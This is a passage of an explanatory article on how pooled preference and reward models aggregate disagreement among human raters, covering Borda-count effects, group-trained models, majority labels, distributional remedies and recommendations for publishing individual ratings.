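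B may well be the better choice for a group that wants a common statement, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. But the developer didn't choose this rule, and the outcome depends on what else is in the data. Even if nobody changed their mind, the model would score A above B if C were left out, or if the comparison between A and B appeared more than twice as often as each of the other two.

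The proof assumes unlimited data, a finite set of texts in which every pair is equally likely to come up, and a model that can give any text any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best solution. Real datasets are limited, neural networks tend to give similar texts similar scores, and pairs are not equally likely to come up. DeepMind, for example, dropped pairs that a participant had rated nearly the same. In practice, the theorem therefore describes a tendency, although the learned scores followed the Borda count closely when Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on artificial data.

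Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of the pupils come from richer families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US programme for students with low incomes. If including the information benefits the poorest 20% by 10 points each and annoys everyone else by 1 point, the average benefit is 1.2 points. The pooled comparisons show only that 80% prefer to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are.

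The pooled model ranks texts by average benefit if people's opinions of every text vary around its average in the same way, and independently from one text to the next. These conditions may roughly hold for summaries of a Reddit post. They are unlikely to hold for politics, where someone who likes the case for a tax rise will probably dislike the case against it, and where some statements split people far more than others.

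The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, if just over a third of A's supporters falsely ranked B below C, A would win. Paid raters have little to gain from this, but a campaign group whose ratings helped train a popular chatbot might try it.

### Whose opinions existing models reflect

Elle compared seven open preference models with American survey answers and found the closest match among less formally educated Southerners. The models favoured the same groups to a fair extent, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 across all groups. The correlation was higher for income groups (0.91) and parties (0.83), but only 0.30 for ethnicity.

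The choice of model mattered more for the overall match. On questions from the PRISM survey, the models scored between 0.73 and 0.93, where 1 means a perfect match with all respondents.

The method could have produced the similar rankings even if these models didn't learn the same group's opinions. Models whose scores barely differ would rank the groups in the same order without having learned anything about the groups' politics. The models date from 2023, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

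### Training on one group's ratings

Researchers can learn how a group's ratings affect a model by training it on that group's ratings alone. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, using ratings by 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the researchers used a small model without safety training to write the answers so that some would be offensive.

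Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are probably differences in odds rather than points on the scale.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings outscored those trained on Black participants' ratings by a similar margin. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

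The composition of the sample affects the model slightly. It is harder to say which result is better, because GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs. If it scores emotional awareness more as liberals would than as conservatives would, it will give the liberal-trained models higher scores whatever conservatives think of them. Ali and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't make the measure neutral between the groups. Showing each group the outputs of both models would have tested whether people prefer the one trained on their own side's ratings.

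### Majority labels

Many datasets discard disagreement before training begins by replacing several people's choices with the majority's. Suppose 60% of the public prefers A to B. If five people chosen at random judge the pair, the majority label will be A 68% of the time, and with 25 people it will be A 85% of the time. Adding raters should improve the estimate of public opinion if the dataset keeps each person's choice, but when it keeps only the majority label, adding raters makes a modest majority look much larger than it is.

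An analysis reviewed by Xu and colleagues found that language models trained with aggregated labels earned the same reward for a decisive answer whether raters had largely agreed or split. Automated judges have a similar fault because developers often make them pick a winner even when people's preferences differ.

Ali and colleagues compared five ways of preparing the toxicity ratings. At least two people had rated each answer, and on about 85% of answers they had given different ratings. The table shows how far each version reduced toxicity compared with no fine-tuning:

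| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest category | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than taking the majority. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. But averaging, shown in the table's second row, did about as well even though it also erases who disagreed, which weakens that conclusion. Majority voting may have done badly because answers had about three raters each, and three people using a five-point scale often give three different ratings, which leaves no majority. The result in the last row also has a simple explanation, since requiring full agreement left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers to train on.

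This experiment also had an agreed aim, to make the models less toxic. Training on contested policy questions has no such aim to measure success against, so the 53% can't be applied to political data. Reducing the five-point ratings to "agree" or "disagree" cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.198. That result seems more likely to hold for political data, because people's views on policy also come in degrees.

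### Remedies and the data they need

Researchers have proposed several ways to keep disagreement in the model. They place very different demands on whoever collects the data:

| Remedy | What the data must contain |
|---|---|
| Predict a spread of scores for each text | Ordinary comparisons, which can be anonymous |
| Match the public's spread of answers | The share of people who gave each answer to every training question |
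| Train one model per group | Each rater's group, with enough ratings from every group |
| Condition on a person's opinion or traits | An opinion or a list of traits linked to each rating |
| Choose whom to ask next | People whom the researchers can ask again, and a prediction of each person's choices |

**A spread of scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues have the model predict two numbers for each text, an average score μ and a spread σ. The chance that someone prefers A to B is then:

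P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ of A − μ of B) / √(σ² of A + σ² of B))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below x. Suppose A's average is 1 point above B's. If both spreads are 0.5, 92% of people should prefer A. If A's spread is 2 and B's is still 0.5, only 69% should. With enough variety in the comparisons, the model can therefore detect that a text is divisive because it keeps losing to texts with lower averages. If the data contain only A and B and the result is 50:50, equal averages fit perfectly whatever the spreads are, so the model still can't distinguish the two camps from the indifferent crowd.

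The researchers tested the method on comparisons collected by Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They didn't include in the model's input which standard applied. The predicted averages accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when they trained the model on the helpfulness data alone, 77% on the harmlessness data alone, and 53% on the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method had detected the raters' different standards.

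They then judged each answer by the bottom of its predicted range instead of by its average. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary pooled model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and this cautious version preferred it 20% of the time. A variant that spreads its prediction over a set of fixed scores, instead of fitting a bell curve, lowered the rate to 13% with the same method. Both were only about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model on helpfulness. For political statements, the same caution would favour texts that nobody strongly dislikes, including vague ones. The spread of predicted scores also doesn't show who disagrees, and careless ratings would widen it just as real disagreement does.

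*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes training language models so that their answers to a question vary as people's do, which requires knowing the distribution of human answers to every question. Training on such data doesn't guarantee that a model will match public opinion. Wu and colleagues compared their simulated populations with a method by Cao and colleagues that fine-tunes a model on real survey results, in this case from 730 questions. On new questions, the distance from real opinion was 0.217 for one model fine-tuned this way and 0.539 for another. The second model had scored 0.394 when simply asked to answer for the country, so fine-tuning seems to have made it worse. The simulated populations used no survey answers, and their distance from real opinion stayed below 0.30 with all four models.

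Training a separate model for each group works best if members of a group agree with one another. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model trained only on conservatives' ratings would still average over a lot of disagreement. Dividing people more finely, by age and religion as well as politics, would make the members of each group more alike but leave fewer ratings to train each model.

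A model that takes each person's written opinion as input, as DeepMind's does, could rank A first for the 60% in the earlier example and B first for the 40%. The developer would then have to openly choose a rule for combining the rankings. Traits such as party are easier to collect than written opinions but give the model less information. When Mahbub and colleagues gave a language model examples of a group's survey answers, it became significantly better at predicting the answers of Democrats and Republicans, but not those of Independents, whose views are probably more mixed.

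Their scoring also hides disagreement within each party, because it counted a prediction as correct if it matched the group's most common answer. They found that sets of examples worked better when the answers were easy to predict from one another, even if the sets were no more accurate. A consistent picture of a typical Republican helps predict what most Republicans think, but it poorly represents a Republican who wants stricter gun laws.

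Existing preference models need more than a description of a group to match it. Elle tried three kinds of description, covering 180 groups, and most models matched the groups better without the descriptions. Those models had not learned to use such information during training, whereas DeepMind's had been trained on thousands of examples that paired opinions with ratings.

**Whom to ask next.** If a developer can afford human ratings for only some comparisons, a language model can guess the rest, but its guesses will be worse for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose choosing the human ratings one at a time:

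1. A model predicts each person's choice in every comparison.
2. Other models estimate how wrong each prediction is likely to be.
3. The program multiplies that error by a weight, which is larger for people whose choices it currently predicts badly and for any group the developer wants to prioritise.
4. It selects the comparison with the largest result, updates that person's expected accuracy, and repeats.

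Under one setting, a question put to someone with an accuracy score of 0.77 counts about 1.8 times as much as an equally useful question put to someone with a score of 0.90.

In a test on invented personas with synthetic preferences, the method used the personas' answers for 20% of comparisons and recovered 75 to 86% of the improvement that a full set of their answers would have brought. A rival selection method recovered 50 to 59%. The full improvement was probably only a few percentage points, and the test doesn't show how the method would work with a real panel.

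The main danger is a prediction that is confident but wrong. Suppose all the models give a 5% chance that a religious voter will prefer a statement, and the voter does prefer it. The estimated error is about 0.05 but the true error is 0.90, so the program is unlikely to ask that voter. Mahbub and colleagues found that human answers helped more when collected on the questions where the model was least certain, but that strategy also misses people about whom the model is confident and wrong. Asking a small random share of people in every round would catch some of these errors.

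### People who disagree with everyone else

Models that predict individual ratings should help people with unusual opinions most, because a pooled model serves them worst. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, using 15 algorithms and 46 datasets in which people had rated English texts for qualities such as politeness or hatefulness. For each person, they measured how often others rated the same texts differently and how large the algorithms' errors were on ratings held back from training.

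Errors were larger for people who disagreed more with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared length of the scale (95% interval 1.6% to 3.3%). On a seven-point scale, this adds 0.9 to the squared error, enough to raise a typical error from 1.5 points to nearly 1.8.

The researchers also expected worse predictions for people who had supplied few ratings, but they found no significant link between the number of ratings and accuracy. This is encouraging for datasets like DeepMind's, where each person answered only about four questions, but it doesn't show that four are enough. The study compared people within the same dataset and didn't test the effect of removing ratings. The algorithms may also rely so heavily on what raters have in common that they make little use of anyone's extra ratings. Finally, participants rated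 short texts rather than choosing between policy statements.

Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. A clearer definition of hate speech may do that without much loss, but guidelines that made people agree about taxing the rich would remove the differences of opinion that researchers set out to collect.

### Telling disagreement from error

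The raters who disagree most with others will include dissenters and people who clicked at random. This is a serious objection to keeping every rating, because a model trained to treat careless ratings as real opinions will learn opinions that nobody holds. Xu and colleagues accept that it is still difficult in practice to separate dissent from carelessness. They argue that better instructions and a clearer interface can reduce errors, but that honest differences will remain.

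Repeated ratings give an estimate of how much is which. If each person rates the same statement twice, half the average squared change between the two ratings estimates the variance due to noise. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves the part due to lasting differences between people:

lasting share = 1 − (average squared change / 2) / total variance

Suppose ratings of a statement on the voting age have a variance of 4, and the average squared change between a person's first and second ratings is 1. The noise variance is half that, 0.5, so lasting differences between people account for 88% of the variation. A muddled statement might have the same variance but an average squared change of 6. Its noise variance would be 3, and lasting differences would account for only 25%. With only one rating per person, the two statements would look equally divisive.

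The calculation assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated. People may remember their first answer, so it is better to repeat the question after some days than in the same session. Someone who misreads the scale the same way both times will also look consistent, and a written reason is more likely to expose that mistake. People who are torn may still be mistaken for careless raters, as may have happened with DeepMind's filter.

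For these reasons, it seems better to use repeats to estimate the noise in each statement than to exclude everyone below a threshold, as DeepMind did in 2022. Repeating a random tenth of the statements would add little to the cost and would help interpret Lowmanstone and colleagues' result. If a dissenter gives the same ratings a week later and the model still can't predict them, the problem lies in the model rather than in random clicking, which no model can predict.

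### What to publish

Nearly all the remedies need individual ratings, which can't be recovered from a majority label. Xu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release each rater's preferences, from which anyone can still calculate the majority. This would also let others study ties, where a person has no preference. Where an AI system has to reach a single decision, they separately suggest recording the differing views alongside it, as courts publish dissenting opinions with a binding ruling. A company that has to settle on one answer for its chatbot could also record who would have preferred another.

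For political data, the release should include every text each person saw, their original scores on the full scale, and an anonymous ID that links each person's ratings. If it contains only the pairs left after filtering, outsiders can't tell whether a missing comparison was a tie or was never made. Repeat ratings should also stay separate. Researchers could mark the records of inconsistent or inattentive people as excluded instead of deleting them, so others can check whether the exclusions changed the balance of opinion.
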